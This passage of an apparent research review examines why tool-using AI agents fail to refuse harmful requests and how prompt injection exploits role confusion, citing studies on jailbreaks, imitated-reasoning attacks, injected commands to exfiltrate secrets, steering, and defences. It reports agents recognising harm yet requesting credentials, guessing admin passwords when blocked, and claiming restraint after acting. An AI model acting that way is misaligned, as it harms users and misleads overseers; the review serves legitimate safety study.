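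This evidence is weakened by the fact that Cartagena and Teixeira scored the final message, which the model wrote after its tool calls. A model could have requested the data, recognized a problem when it arrived and then declined to pass it on. That would still be a failure, because the model had already sent the forbidden query, but the model would have refused late rather than ignored its own refusal. The study also never gave the models the same requests without tools, so it doesn't measure how much less often they refuse with tools than in chat. It does show that a refusal in words is poor evidence that an agent has not acted.

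### What the system message changes

Cartagena and Teixeira ran each scenario with three system messages. The neutral message told the model to use the available tools to help. The safety message also told it to check that a request was authorized and to explain any refusal instead of calling tools. The third told it to call tools early and often. The table gives the share of harmful requests for which the model attempted no forbidden call.

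| Model | Neutral | Safety stressed | Tool use encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |

The safety message raised the share of interactions without a forbidden call for every model, and more than doubled it for GPT-5.2. The models could avoid many of these calls without further training, which fits the idea that they recognized the problem but did not refuse by default. But a model that stopped using tools altogether would also score well on this measure, so some of the improvement may reflect general caution.

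DeepSeek V3.2's share rose from 21% to 50% when the system message encouraged tool use, apparently because the model made fewer tool calls of every kind. It used no tools in 35% of interactions under the encouraging message, up from 7% under the neutral one.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the leading model, made no tool calls in 74% of interactions under the neutral message. Among interactions with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude Sonnet 4.5's advantage came mainly from avoiding tools. But models also refuse harmful requests here by not calling a tool, so excluding interactions without calls removes many of its successful refusals. The adjusted figures show that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was seldom safe once it had started to use tools, but they don't show that it refused no better than the other models.

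In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that the prompt was a jailbreak attempt and that it should not help bypass security. It then requested four secret credentials, reasoning that the tools' own access controls would decide whether the user could have them. This suggests that a model with tools may fail to refuse because it relies on other systems to enforce safety. An automated classifier found some version of noticing a risk and acting anyway in 222 of the 254 unsafe Claude interactions it examined. The classifier relied on keywords and nobody checked its reliability, so the share is only a rough indication.

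### Requests worded as tool operations

The wording of a request can add to the effect of tools. *Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety* (ICML 2026) used 1,040 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair had the same harmful aim, but one stated the request directly and the other expressed it as a series of tool operations. When the prompt also presented the model as an agent, the tool-operation version lowered refusal from 85.2% to 45.0% for gpt-oss-20b, from 76.9% to 46.3% for DeepSeek-Chat and from 80.7% to 69.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

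A language model judged that nearly all the pairs had the same meaning. But their wording differed, and the past-tense experiments showed that wording alone can greatly change whether a model refuses. The result therefore doesn't separate the effect of dialogue state from that of surface content, whereas Rodríguez and colleagues kept the request fixed.

The type of harm also mattered. With tool wording, the models complied with more than half of the requests in categories such as fraud and discrimination but still refused most hate speech. Hateful text is harmful wherever it appears, but a fraud can consist of steps that each look like ordinary office work, such as finding a record or sending a message, so a model has to infer the harm from their combination. Tools may weaken refusal most for requests whose harm is already less obvious, which would match the results for low-scoring requests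 in Rodríguez and colleagues' study.

### Graphical interfaces

A model can also operate a computer through its graphical interface, as a person would with a mouse and keyboard. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes a small pilot test of this setting. A second model acted as an auditor and tried to get Opus 4.6 to misbehave on an isolated computer with a word processor and a spreadsheet program.

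The auditor elicited some kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text-only tests. Opus 4.6 put detailed instructions for making mustard gas into a spreadsheet in one case, and helped with the accounts of what appeared to be a violent criminal gang in another. Claude Opus 4.5 gave similar results. Anthropic concluded that its standard alignment training was probably less effective in graphical interfaces.

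The company repeated the finding in a separate report on sabotage risks. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), that report described the models as "knowingly supporting — in small ways" efforts toward chemical weapons. The word "knowingly" again suggests that the models recognized the harm but didn't refuse. The pilot is good evidence that this weakness existed, but weak evidence about its size or cause, because the system card gives examples rather than rates and the auditor adapted to each reply instead of holding the request fixed.

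Later Claude models seem to resist misuse better overall. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model cooperated with misuse less than any other model in Anthropic's automated audit. Opus 5's results on agentic safety, which included malicious computer use, were comparable to or better than those of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, a later model, refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models.

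These comparisons are between models, so they don't show whether a given model still refuses less often in a graphical interface than in chat. A model could improve in both settings and keep the same gap. To measure the gap, researchers would need to give the same model the same harmful requests in both settings.

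## Does refusal hold partway through a task?

Most of the experiments with tools measured a model's first decision, before any tool had returned a result. An agent also makes many later decisions that the standard safety example doesn't cover, such as how to respond to what a tool returned, whether to continue a plan that may have turned out to be harmful, and whether to resume work after the user has answered a question.

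### After a tool has returned a result

In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models that read images as well as text. Their three benchmarks pair harmful questions with pictures, such as a photo of a pickpocket with a question about how to do the same. Each model answered with and without four tools for examining the picture: zoom, text recognition, object labeling and a code interpreter. Every answer was text, so one judge could score both conditions the same way, which was not possible in Rodríguez and colleagues' comparison.

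A refusal failure was an answer that neither declined nor warned of the risk. With tools, the failure rate rose for every model on every benchmark, by an average of 5.7 percentage points. It rose from 13.6% to 18.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4 and from 38.7% to 51.3% for GLM-5V-Turbo, which had the largest increase. Failures also rose from 33.1% to 48.2% in Google's own tool-using version of Gemini 3 Flash, so the effect doesn't depend on the researchers' setup. A shorter system message changed the results very little.

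Takehi and colleagues propose two explanations. Under *context dilution*, tool results pile up after the request and make its harmful aim less prominent. Under *displaced focus*, the model focuses more on describing what its tools found and less on safety.

One test for dilution used requests that a model had refused without tools, and sorted its tool-using runs by the number of calls. Failures were close to zero with no calls and rose steadily with one, two, and three or more. But the models chose how many calls to make, so the decision to comply could have caused the calls. A model that recognizes the harm at once has no reason to examine the picture, while one that has decided to help will probably make several calls. To rule this out, researchers would have to assign the number of calls at random, for example by placing a fixed number of harmless calls and results in the history.

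In a second test, the researchers discarded the final answer of a model that had used tools, repeated the original question and picture in a new user message, and let the model answer again. The repeated text did not mention safety. Failures fell by an average of 7.6%. If this is a relative reduction, it equals about 2.9 percentage points, or half the increase that came with tools. If it means percentage points, the reduction was larger than that increase.

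This fits context dilution, but restating the request also changed the dialogue state. The model got a second attempt, could no longer call tools, and was again starting an answer to a harmful user message, as in the standard training example. *Any-Depth Alignment* similarly restored refusal by inserting the tokens that open an assistant turn, without repeating the request. A control with a neutral new message, such as a request for the final answer, would show how much of the improvement came from repeating the harmful request.

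Extra text alone has no consistent effect on refusal. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to harmful AgentHarm tasks. With random padding, refusals rose from about 5% to 40% for GPT-4.1-nano, fell sharply from about 80% for Grok 4 Fast, and stayed high for GPT-5. Grok 4 Fast also became unable to complete harmless tasks, so its drop in refusals may reflect a general breakdown. If length alone weakened refusal, we would expect refusals to fall in all three models.

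The evidence for displaced focus is how the models began their answers. Among requests that a model refused both with and without tools, 55.6% of the answers without tools opened with a direct refusal and 25.8% with a safety concern. With tools, 52.3% opened with a description of the picture or the tool results. Since all these answers ended in refusal, the change in opening can't by itself explain the failures. It could still matter for requests that a model is less certain to refuse, because earlier experiments found that refusal depends heavily on the first few words of the answer.

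The most informative test used a zoom tool that returned the original picture unchanged. The failure rate was 34.2%, compared with 34.0% for a working zoom tool, so cropping out the harmful part of the picture or revealing distracting details doesn't explain the failures. Returning the picture also repeated half of the original request, but this didn't help, which suggests that the benefit in the restating test came mostly from the repeated question or the new user turn. The test is limited because zooming alone may have had only a small effect. Across all 11 models, the failure rate rose from about 32.3% without tools to 38.0% with all four, so if the zoom results cover the same models, most of the increase came from the other tools.

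The harmful question and picture were the same with and without tools, and what the zoom tool returned made almost no difference. This suggests that the cause was the dialogue state rather than the content. Which part of the state matters is unclear, because tool exposure, tool calling and the additional text all changed together.

### When the harm appears during the task

In Takehi and colleagues' tests, the request was harmful from the start. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested computer-use agents on 300 tasks in which harmless instructions led to harm along the way. For example, an agent might have to forward a document that turned out to contain passwords. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did something harmful in at least one of three runs on 73.0% of the tasks, and Claude 4.5 Opus did so on 48.0%.

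When these models refused, they nearly always did so at the first step. After the fifth step, they refused only one or two tasks per step. Ding and colleagues conclude that safety training acts mainly when the model first encounters a task and rarely afterward. But the timing alone can't establish this, because tasks with an obvious danger on the first screen end early, so the later steps contain tasks whose danger the model has already missed. A fairer test would withhold the evidence of harm until the agent is well into the task.

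*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) builds such a test from 600 scenarios. In one of them, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. According to one page, she is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. According to another, the session is in a 40 °C hot tub. Neither page is alarming alone, so the agent has to combine them to recognize the danger. In a second version, the user's instruction also includes a sentence stating the danger. In a third, the tub is at 32 °C and the booking is safe. The table shows results for some of the models.

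| Model | Harmful booking, danger only on screen | Harmful booking, user states the danger | Safe version completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max, no reasoning | 91.6% | 10.9% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Max, high reasoning | 47.3% | 1.6% | 95.3% |
| Kimi-K3, maximum reasoning | 37.8% | 3.4% | 97.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, high reasoning | 17.5% | 1.1% | 93.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low reasoning | 3.6% | 0.0% | 83.6% |
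| Claude Opus 5.5, low reasoning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 78.4% |

Some models can stop partway through a task. Among the runs that stopped when the danger was only on screen, none stopped on reading the email, and about half stopped at the booking form, where one of the decisive facts often appeared. Even when the user had stated the danger, the agents never refused on the instruction alone, but opened the pages and stopped once these confirmed the problem. The timing of a refusal seems to depend on when the evidence arrives, so the first-step refusals in Ding and colleagues' tests don't show a fixed limit. However, the users in these runs have no harmful aim, so the runs test caution about accidents more than refusal of misuse.

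The models that went ahead could often identify when to stop. Zhou and colleagues showed models with reasoning the same pages and asked whether to proceed. The models answered no in 90% to 97% of the harmful cases, yet carried out 18% to 51% of those harms when acting as agents. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 wrote down the conflict in 81% to 87% of the runs in which it then made the harmful booking.

This looks like recognition without refusal, but it could also result from how little each agent could see of earlier steps. Each agent received only the three most recent screenshots and could read emails and records only in those images. Its input also left out its reasoning from earlier steps. By the time it confirmed a booking, a fact from the first email had probably disappeared from its input unless the agent had repeated it in a reply. The user's instruction stayed in the input throughout,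 which may partly explain why a warning there worked so much better.

One experiment fits this explanation. Just before the final click, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash whether the booking should go ahead. It said to stop in 29% to 45% of harmful cases when the fact about the person was on the booking site, but in only 2% to 14% when the fact had appeared in the earlier email. Loss of information would produce this pattern even if refusal had not weakened. The problem extends beyond safety. When a spending limit replaced the safety limit and appeared only on screen, the same model broke it in 100% of runs without reasoning and 92.6% of runs with reasoning.

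*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that models did not generally do worse on problems that appeared late. It tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the right response was to act in one version and to decline or ask for clarification in the other, and a model passed only if it handled both correctly. The kind of problem predicted success better than whether it was visible at the start or emerged during the task. On average, models passed about 55% of the pairs in which a risk emerged during the task and 36% of those in which a high-stakes action was apparent from the start. The tasks in these categories differed, so this doesn't show that discovering a problem late helps, but it counts against the idea that models generally lose the ability to stop once they have started.

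In 74% of the failures where the problem emerged during the task, the agent had received the decisive information from a tool and continued anyway. In 2.6% of all runs that called for restraint, the agent took the action and then claimed to have held back.

### Harm spread over harmless steps

A task can also consist of steps that each look harmless. Ding and colleagues examined a system in which one model divides a task into subtasks and another carries them out. They chose 43 tasks that Claude 4.5 Sonnet had refused when working alone but carried out within the system. Sonnet caused harm on 27.9% of these tasks when it received the original instruction again, and on 79.1% when it received the complete list of subtasks instead.

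This difference comes from the content rather than the stage of the task, because Sonnet received the whole list before it started. Dividing the task removed the purpose that made it recognizable as harmful. Sonnet did not recover that purpose when it tried to reconstruct the original instruction from the list, since its reconstructions led to harm 86.1% of the time. The 43 tasks had already shown a large gap between the two settings, so the result overstates the effect for tasks in general.

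A model can also detect harm late in a task and still not refuse. *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) applied classifiers to the activations of a system that searches the web and writes reports. The classifiers labeled the material neutral at the search stage and consistently harmful by the writing stage, but the system wrote the report anyway. The stages had different assigned roles and received different amounts of material, so the result doesn't show which difference prevented a refusal.

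### Do models stop once they have started?

A model that has already taken harmful steps might continue because its earlier actions serve as examples, much as in many-shot prompts. In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) described three harmful past actions to 17 models and asked them to choose the next one from two safe and two unsafe options. Under a neutral system message, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never chose an unsafe action in 100 scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose one in 76% of scenarios, though this fell to 47% when the order of the options changed.

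A history of harmful actions was therefore not enough to make the leading Claude and GPT-5 models continue. The history had much more influence when the system message also told the models to stay consistent with their past behavior. The same instruction had little effect after safe actions. The neutral tests did not include a harmless history, so they don't show how much of Gemini's result came from the history. The models also read a summary of past actions and picked from a list, which is easier than noticing a reason to stop during real work.

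Agents sometimes refuse partway through a task. In Hadeliya and colleagues' tests, a small share of refusals came after at least one tool call, and longer padding increased that share, especially for Grok 4 Fast. By the time an agent refuses, it may already have gathered private information or sent a message.

Agents may also start to behave unsafely only after they get stuck. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) gave coding agents tasks they could not complete by permitted means. Every unsafe action the researchers detected, such as guessing an administrator password, came after the agent had enough evidence to conclude that it was blocked. Gemini 3.5 Flash took such actions in 18.0% of these runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 4.1%.

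Adding a tool that let the agent hand the problem to a human lowered the share of runs with an unsafe action from 3.89% to 0.68%, so a new tool can make agents safer when it gives them an acceptable way to stop. With the results from *SEAM* and *AgentAbstain*, this suggests that behavior late in a task depends heavily on what information the agent retains and what alternatives it has, as well as on how far the task has progressed.

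### After a clarifying question

A model that asks a clarifying question has neither refused nor complied. If the user's answer reveals a harmful purpose, the model then has to decide whether to refuse in a conversation where it has already shown some willingness to help. No published experiment appears to test directly whether that earlier willingness makes refusal less likely. *SEAM* and *AgentAbstain* both count a clarifying question as a safe outcome, so they don't measure what happens after the user replies.

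*ASPI* (2026) treats clarification as a separate state of an agent, but it studies prompt injection through the user's reply rather than refusal of a harmful request.

The closest evidence on refusal comes from *Useless but Safe?* (2026), in which Zheng, Morgan and colleagues gave 14 models 398 requests that sounded harmful but had a harmless purpose. One example was asking how to impersonate a celebrity online for a marketing course. The simulated user explained the purpose later in some conversations, and in others only objected, rephrased the request or made neutral remarks. A judge rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and each conversation's score was the highest rating among its answers.

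All 14 models gave more harmful answers when the user explained the purpose. The average harmfulness rating was 3.6 with an explanation and 2.8 without one for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2.7 and 2.1 for GPT-5.4, and 2.1 and 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The explanations also made the answers much more useful, so some of the models' initial caution had been unnecessary. A cautious first answer gave little lasting protection, because conversations ended at similar levels of harmfulness regardless. But the users gave their explanations without the models asking a question first. The explanations also added content, so the comparison can't separate the effect of that content from the effect of the dialogue state.

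A direct test could use the fraudulent bank email from earlier. The user first asks for a message that tells a bank's customers to confirm their passwords, and then reveals that the sender is not the bank. Researchers would keep these facts and their wording fixed and compare the next reply in three conditions:

- The user gives all the information in one message.
- The user adds the decisive fact in a second message, after a neutral acknowledgment from the assistant.
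- The user gives the same fact in answer to the assistant's question about who is sending the email.

Each condition would need the same number of samples and a harmless version in which the sender is the bank's security team running an authorized training exercise. Fixed assistant messages would keep the histories comparable, and a second round could use questions the model wrote itself. If refusal followed a general rule, the model should decline the fraudulent email equally often in all three conditions. A lower refusal rate in both two-turn conditions would point to the extra turn, while a lower rate only after the question would show that asking for clarification weakens refusal. Measuring the harm signal at the same point would show whether the model failed to recognize the fraud or recognized it and continued.

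## Do models tell who is speaking by the role tags or by the style?

A model should decline to write the fraudulent bank email no matter who asks for it, but to resist prompt injection it also has to consider where an instruction comes from. "Send the March invoices to this address" is an ordinary request if the user types it, but only text to summarize if it appears on a web page the user wants summarized. The words are the same in both cases, so the model can handle both correctly only if it can identify their source.

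### Perceiving a role or memorizing an attack

Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model could resist a prompt injection. With *role perception*, the model identifies the text as tool output and therefore doesn't follow instructions in it. With *attack memorization*, it recognizes that the text resembles attacks from its training, such as requests to upload a file of passwords.

Role perception would support a general rule about who may give instructions, so it should protect against injections that were not in the training data, whatever their wording, as long as they arrive in tool output. Memorization depends on surface content and should protect only against attacks similar to those in the training data. It also interferes with legitimate work, because a model that has learned to distrust a certain kind of upload will hesitate when the user wants one.

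Ye and colleagues argue that current models rely on memorization. They cite tests in which models resist nearly every attack on a fixed list, while human testers who adapt their attacks succeed almost every time. Memorizing the listed attacks would explain this gap, but skilled testers might also have found ways to disrupt role perception, so the gap alone doesn't show which kind of resistance failed.

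### How role probes work

To measure directly which role a model assigns to a piece of text, researchers can train a classifier to predict each token's role from the model's activations. But a classifier trained on ordinary conversations could label nearly every token correctly from style alone, because style and tags go together there. Text in user tags tends to be questions and requests, and text in reasoning tags sounds like analysis.

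Ye and colleagues removed this confound by wrapping each of 250 passages of web text and other non-conversational writing in system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool tags in turn. Since every passage appears under every role, neither topic nor style can help predict the role. The role can be predicted only from the tags' effect on the activations of the text between them.

At each layer, they trained a linear classifier, the role probe, to estimate the probability of each role r from a token's activations h:

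P(r | h) = exp(wᵣ·h + bᵣ) / Σₖ exp(wₖ·h + bₖ)

The probe learns the weights w and b, and the sum runs over all the roles. The researchers left out the tag tokens. Where a chat template would have placed one role later than the others, they also added filler text so that position wouldn't reveal the role. A token's reasoning score is the probe's probability for the reasoning role, and scores for the other roles are defined the same way.

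### One conversation under different tags

Ye and colleagues first tested a short conversation in which a user asked gpt-oss-20b how to grow tomatoes. They ran the user's questions, the model's reasoning and its replies through the model three times, changing only the tags between runs.

| Tags | Average reasoning score of the model's reasoning |
|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
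| Whole conversation in user tags | 85% |

With correct tags, the user's text had a reasoning score of 3% and the replies had one of 5%, so the probe worked on real dialogue even though its training data contained none. More surprisingly, its scores hardly changed when the tags were removed, although it had learned only the effect of tags. In the third condition, the reasoning was enclosed in user tags but had a user score of only 2%.

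Text written in the style of reasoning therefore changes the model's activations in much the same way as reasoning tags do. When the style and the tags conflict, the style affects the score more.

For agents, the important conflict is between user-style text and tool tags, because a planted command usually reads like a user's message. Ye and colleagues tested this conflict on four open models, using 200 conversations between people and assistants. They scored the users' messages in their correct tags and again in tool tags.

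| Model | User score in user tags | User score in tool tags | Tool score in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tags had some effect, since the user score fell by 3.0 to 12.1 percentage points in every model. But it would have fallen to nearly zero if the tags determined the perceived role. Likewise, text in the assistant's style still had an assistant score of 85% to 98% in tool tags.

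Speaker role is part of the dialogue state, but these models seem to infer it largely from how the text is written, which complicates the distinction between dialogue state and surface content. Training a model to ignore commands in tool output would then help only when the text also resembles tool output.

### From role scores to behavior

A misread role matters for safety only if it changes what the model does. Ye and colleagues tried to get answers to harmful requests by adding text that imitated a model's own reasoning. When they reworded this text to remove the style but keep the argument, the average attack success rate fell from 61% to 10%. In gpt-oss-20b, the reasoning score of the added text fell from 79% to 29%. The model's real reasoning scored 68%, lower than the imitation before rewording.

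The researchers then sorted 626 attempts by reasoning score. The attack succeeded in 9% of attempts in the lowest-scoring group and 90% in the highest. But the sample combined the original and reworded texts. The originals scored higher and succeeded more often, so part of the rise reflects the difference between the two versions. Rewording can also change how clear or persuasive a text is, which might affect the success rate without any change in perceived role.

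A second experiment avoided this problem by keeping the attacker's command the same and varying only the text around it. An agent built on gpt-oss-20b had to summarize a web page that contained a command to send out a file of secrets. Ye and colleagues used 212 framings, some of which attributed the command to a user, some to another source and some to nobody. They measured the user score of the command's own tokens before the agent responded. Across 1,000 trials, the attack's success rate rose from 2% in the lowest-scoring group to 70% in the highest.

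The score could have predicted success merely because framings that named the user worked better. To check this, Ye and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that included the source named in the framing:

log-odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01·U + 0.84·(user named) − 0.64·(tool named)

U is the user score, from 0 to 1, and each term in parentheses is 1 if the framing named that source and 0 otherwise. Among framings that named the same kind of source, the odds of success were e^0.601, or about 1.8, times as high when the user score was 0.1 higher. The score therefore contained information beyond the attacker's label. The experiment covered one model, one command and ten web pages, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

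### Later text seems less like system text

Position can also affect the perceived role. Earlier research found that system messages lose their priority over user messages as they get longer. To see why, Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted a correctly tagged system message about 100 tokens after the start.

Untagged text at the very beginning had a system score close to 100%, and the score fell almost steadily as the text went on. The real system message scored only about 5%, close to the untagged text just before it, so its tags made almost no difference. In ordinary use, the system message comes first, so a model can learn to identify it by position. Researchers have found the same kind of shortcut in training meant to separate roles.

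On 160 prompts in which the system and user messages gave conflicting instructions, the ratio of system score to user score also predicted which instruction gpt-oss-20b would follow, with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for prompt length alone. Ye and colleagues tested the effect of position only in gpt-oss-20b, and they note that developers train models on system messages in very different ways.

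### Could a separate signal from the tags survive?

The probes show that style can reproduce the effect of a tag, but they could miss a second effect that only tags have. Suppose, for illustration, that tags change the activations along two directions, a and b, while style changes them only along a. Both directions predict the tag when the text is identical, so a probe might learn to add them:

role score = a + b

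Suppose a probe adds the values of two directions, a and b, and classifies text as user text if the sum is positive and as tool output if it is negative. Tool tags contribute −1 to each direction, and a user-like style contributes +5 to a only. For tool output written in a user-like style, a is 4, b is −1 and the sum is 3, so the probe classifies it as user text even though b correctly identifies it as tool output. To find b, researchers would have to train a probe on text whose style and tags vary independently.

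Behavior also shows that models don't ignore tags completely. Inserting the tokens that open an assistant turn into the middle of harmful answers brought refusal back, and many-shot prompts worked much better on a small Llama model when they used real role tags than when they used made-up ones.

In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe could tell if a model was meant to follow a command, even when the formatting was misleading. They gave Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B the same short commands either as instructions to carry out or as notes to summarize, with and without quotation marks. In the strictest test, they reversed the link between quotation marks and the command's status between the probe's training data and its test data. The probe still distinguished instructions from notes, with an AUROC of 0.92 in both models. A classifier that used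 only features such as length, position and punctuation scored 0.51, close to guessing.

These models evidently distinguish commands to be followed from commands to be processed. But both versions appeared in a user message, and the surrounding wording determined which kind of command it was, so the test doesn't show that the models keep a separate record of role tags.

A signal that researchers can read may also have little influence on the model's actions. Yu and colleagues tested this by changing activations along the direction that separated instructions from notes. In a simple task where Qwen chose between a weather tool and a calculator, swapping only the component along this direction between two requests flipped 82% to 98% of choices at layers 18 to 22 and none at layers 8 to 16. But both requests were user instructions, so the direction must have carried information beyond the source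 of a command.

The direction helped little against real injections. In simulated office tasks involving the messaging service Slack, it lowered the attack success rate on Llama only from 32.5% to 31.6%. A direction computed from successful and failed attacks in the same setting lowered the rate to 19.5%.

These more effective directions did not transfer well either. In Qwen, a direction estimated from tool outputs reduced the success rate of attacks through tool outputs from 85.2% to 15.4%, but hardly affected attacks through Slack messages or the agent's stored memory. This resembles the earlier finding that harm directions from chat and tool use overlap only partly. A model may represent similar information in several dialogue states but need different changes in each to act safely.

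### Does the perceived role cause the failure?

A role score could predict whether an attack works without measuring why it works. Style might make a model comply for some other reason and also raise the role score. Mogford, a professional security tester, examined this possibility in an online replication with gpt-oss-20b. The main results were in the same direction as the original ones, but not exactly the same size.

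Mogford then kept the text fixed and changed the model's activations along the probe's reasoning direction. The reasoning score changed, but compliance did not. The control, a direction computed from the difference between successful and refused attempts, also had almost no effect. The method may therefore have been too weak to change compliance at all, so the result is not strong evidence against a causal role.

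Mogford got a larger effect by replacing the activations for the whole added text with those from the reworded version, which lowered success from 75% to 25%. But a random change of the same size lowered it just as much, so the drop can't be attributed to the role.

Two other results made Mogford doubt that the probe measures the cause of success. About 95% of the difference between the activations for the original and reworded texts lay outside the probe's role directions, and the reasoning score no longer predicted success among texts of the same style. The experiments used only 16 harmful requests, so they are weak evidence either way.

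One of the original researchers replied that the probe measures a consequence of role perception and that the model may not use the probe's direction. The researcher gave more weight to the agent experiment, which varied the framing of a command but kept the command the same. The researcher could think of no realistic factor other than perceived role that would both raise the user score and make the agent comply. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the framings having no other relevant effect. A framing might, for example, make the command more noticeable by separating it from the rest of the page.

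A follow-up experiment by other researchers gives more direct support. They computed the difference between one command's activations when the preceding text attributed it to a user and when the text attributed it to a tool. Adding this difference to the activations of a command with a tool label raised the attack success rate from nearly zero to nearly 80%. Steering a command with a user label in the opposite direction lowered its success rate to nearly zero. The text stayed the same during steering, so the change in activations must have affected the agent's behavior. The difference may include other effects of the attributions, but the result makes it unlikely that perceived role is only a side effect in agent injections. The evidence is still weaker for imitated reasoning.

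### Results beyond the original models

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) tested an adapted role probe on two newer open models. It measured how well several internal signals separated 2,000 injections per model from 1,000 harmless prompts. The role probe measured how much the injected text resembled system text. The table gives the AUROC separately for successful and failed attacks.

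| Signal | Qwen3.6-35B, succeeded | Qwen3.6-35B, failed | Gemma-4-26B, succeeded | Gemma-4-26B, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role probe | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Shift of attention away from the user's task | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Probe trained to detect injections | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

The role probe was better at detecting successful attacks than failed ones in both models, as we would expect if role confusion helps attacks succeed. But the shift in attention was a stronger sign of a successful attack. Perceived role may be one of several influences on the model's attention, or the attention measure may be closer to the final decision.

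The probe trained to detect injections showed the opposite pattern and was best at detecting attacks that failed. Perhaps models have learned to resist the most recognizable attacks, which would fit attack memorization. But the successful and failed attacks were worded differently, so the comparison can't confirm this.

Recognizing an injection doesn't guarantee resistance either. Gupta and Tembey describe a study by Dong and colleagues of 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B encountered an injection and a probe detected it. In 47.0% of these turns, the model explicitly recognized the risk but did nothing to defend against it.

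Resistance also varied among the models that Ye and colleagues attacked. Without the imitated reasoning, each of the six main models gave harmful answers at most 4% of the time. With it, the rate exceeded 80% for o4-mini and both gpt-oss models, but was between 17% and 52% for the GPT-5 family. The probes covered only open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so they can't show whether the more resistant closed models perceived roles better.

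In a later write-up, Ye and colleagues report that leading closed models now mostly resist this attack. The researchers suspect that these models have learned to discount reasoning that doesn't sound like their own, rather than learned to identify their reasoning by its tags. If so, the defense would still depend on style, and a better imitation might work. The models might also begin to discount their genuine reasoning, which would make it a poorer guide to what they will do. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers couldn't test it because they couldn't apply their probes to closed models.

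Role confusion can also occur without an attacker. The write-up describes cases where Claude wrote text in its own turn that sounded like a user's command and later treated it as a real instruction. An agent that did this could in effect approve its own actions.

Larger models may have other ways of recognizing their own text. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether frontier models can tell when someone has inserted or edited their earlier messages. This also matters for the prefilling experiments on answer position, because a model that recognizes that it didn't write a harmful opening may respond differently than it would to its own.

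### Marking the role on every token

Each token between two role tags enters the model as a list of numbers, called an embedding, that is the same whatever the token's role. Several groups have tried to encode the role in the embedding.

*Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) adds a learned vector to each token's embedding, with different vectors for system, user, data and output text. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) extends this design with more learned role vectors. *ASIDE* (2025) represents a token differently depending on whether it belongs to an instruction or to data. In all three, software supplies the role label, so an attacker can't change it by writing in a different style. But the model still has to learn to use the label when the text's style matches a different role.

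*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for such changes. It argues that no model can prevent every injection if instructions and data share embeddings and nothing in the architecture keeps them apart. One reason it gives is that a finite training set can't cover the unlimited ways to express the same command. The argument doesn't imply that attacks must succeed often.

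Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, also changed how the model uses the labels. Their design gives each token i an origin rᵢ, which can be system, assistant, user or untrusted data. It adds an origin vector to the token's embedding and a learned number to the attention score between tokens i and j:

xᵢ = E_token(i) + α·E_origin(rᵢ)

attention score = qᵢ·kⱼ/√d + B(rᵢ, rⱼ)

The attention score combines the standard formula, which depends on the tokens' contents, with a term B, which depends only on their origins. The researchers set B to a large negative number wherever assistant or user text would attend to untrusted text, and then trained the model further. The model therefore gives untrusted text very little weight in those cases, whatever its style.

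They tested the design on four models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters. On one set of attacks that differed from the training data, attacks succeeded against Mistral-7B 43.6% of the time without a defense, 17.8% after fine-tuning on the same examples without the new components, and 0.03% with the new components. For Llama-3-8B, the rates were 21.3%, 2.3% and 0.03%.

Most of the protection came from the attention term. When Zhang and colleagues turned it off in the finished Llama model but kept the origin vectors, attacks similar to those in training succeeded 72.0% of the time, compared with 32.5% for the original model. This shows that a model can have a correct role label on every token and still follow the wrong text. It doesn't prove that embeddings alone can't work, because the model had learned to depend on the attention term during training.

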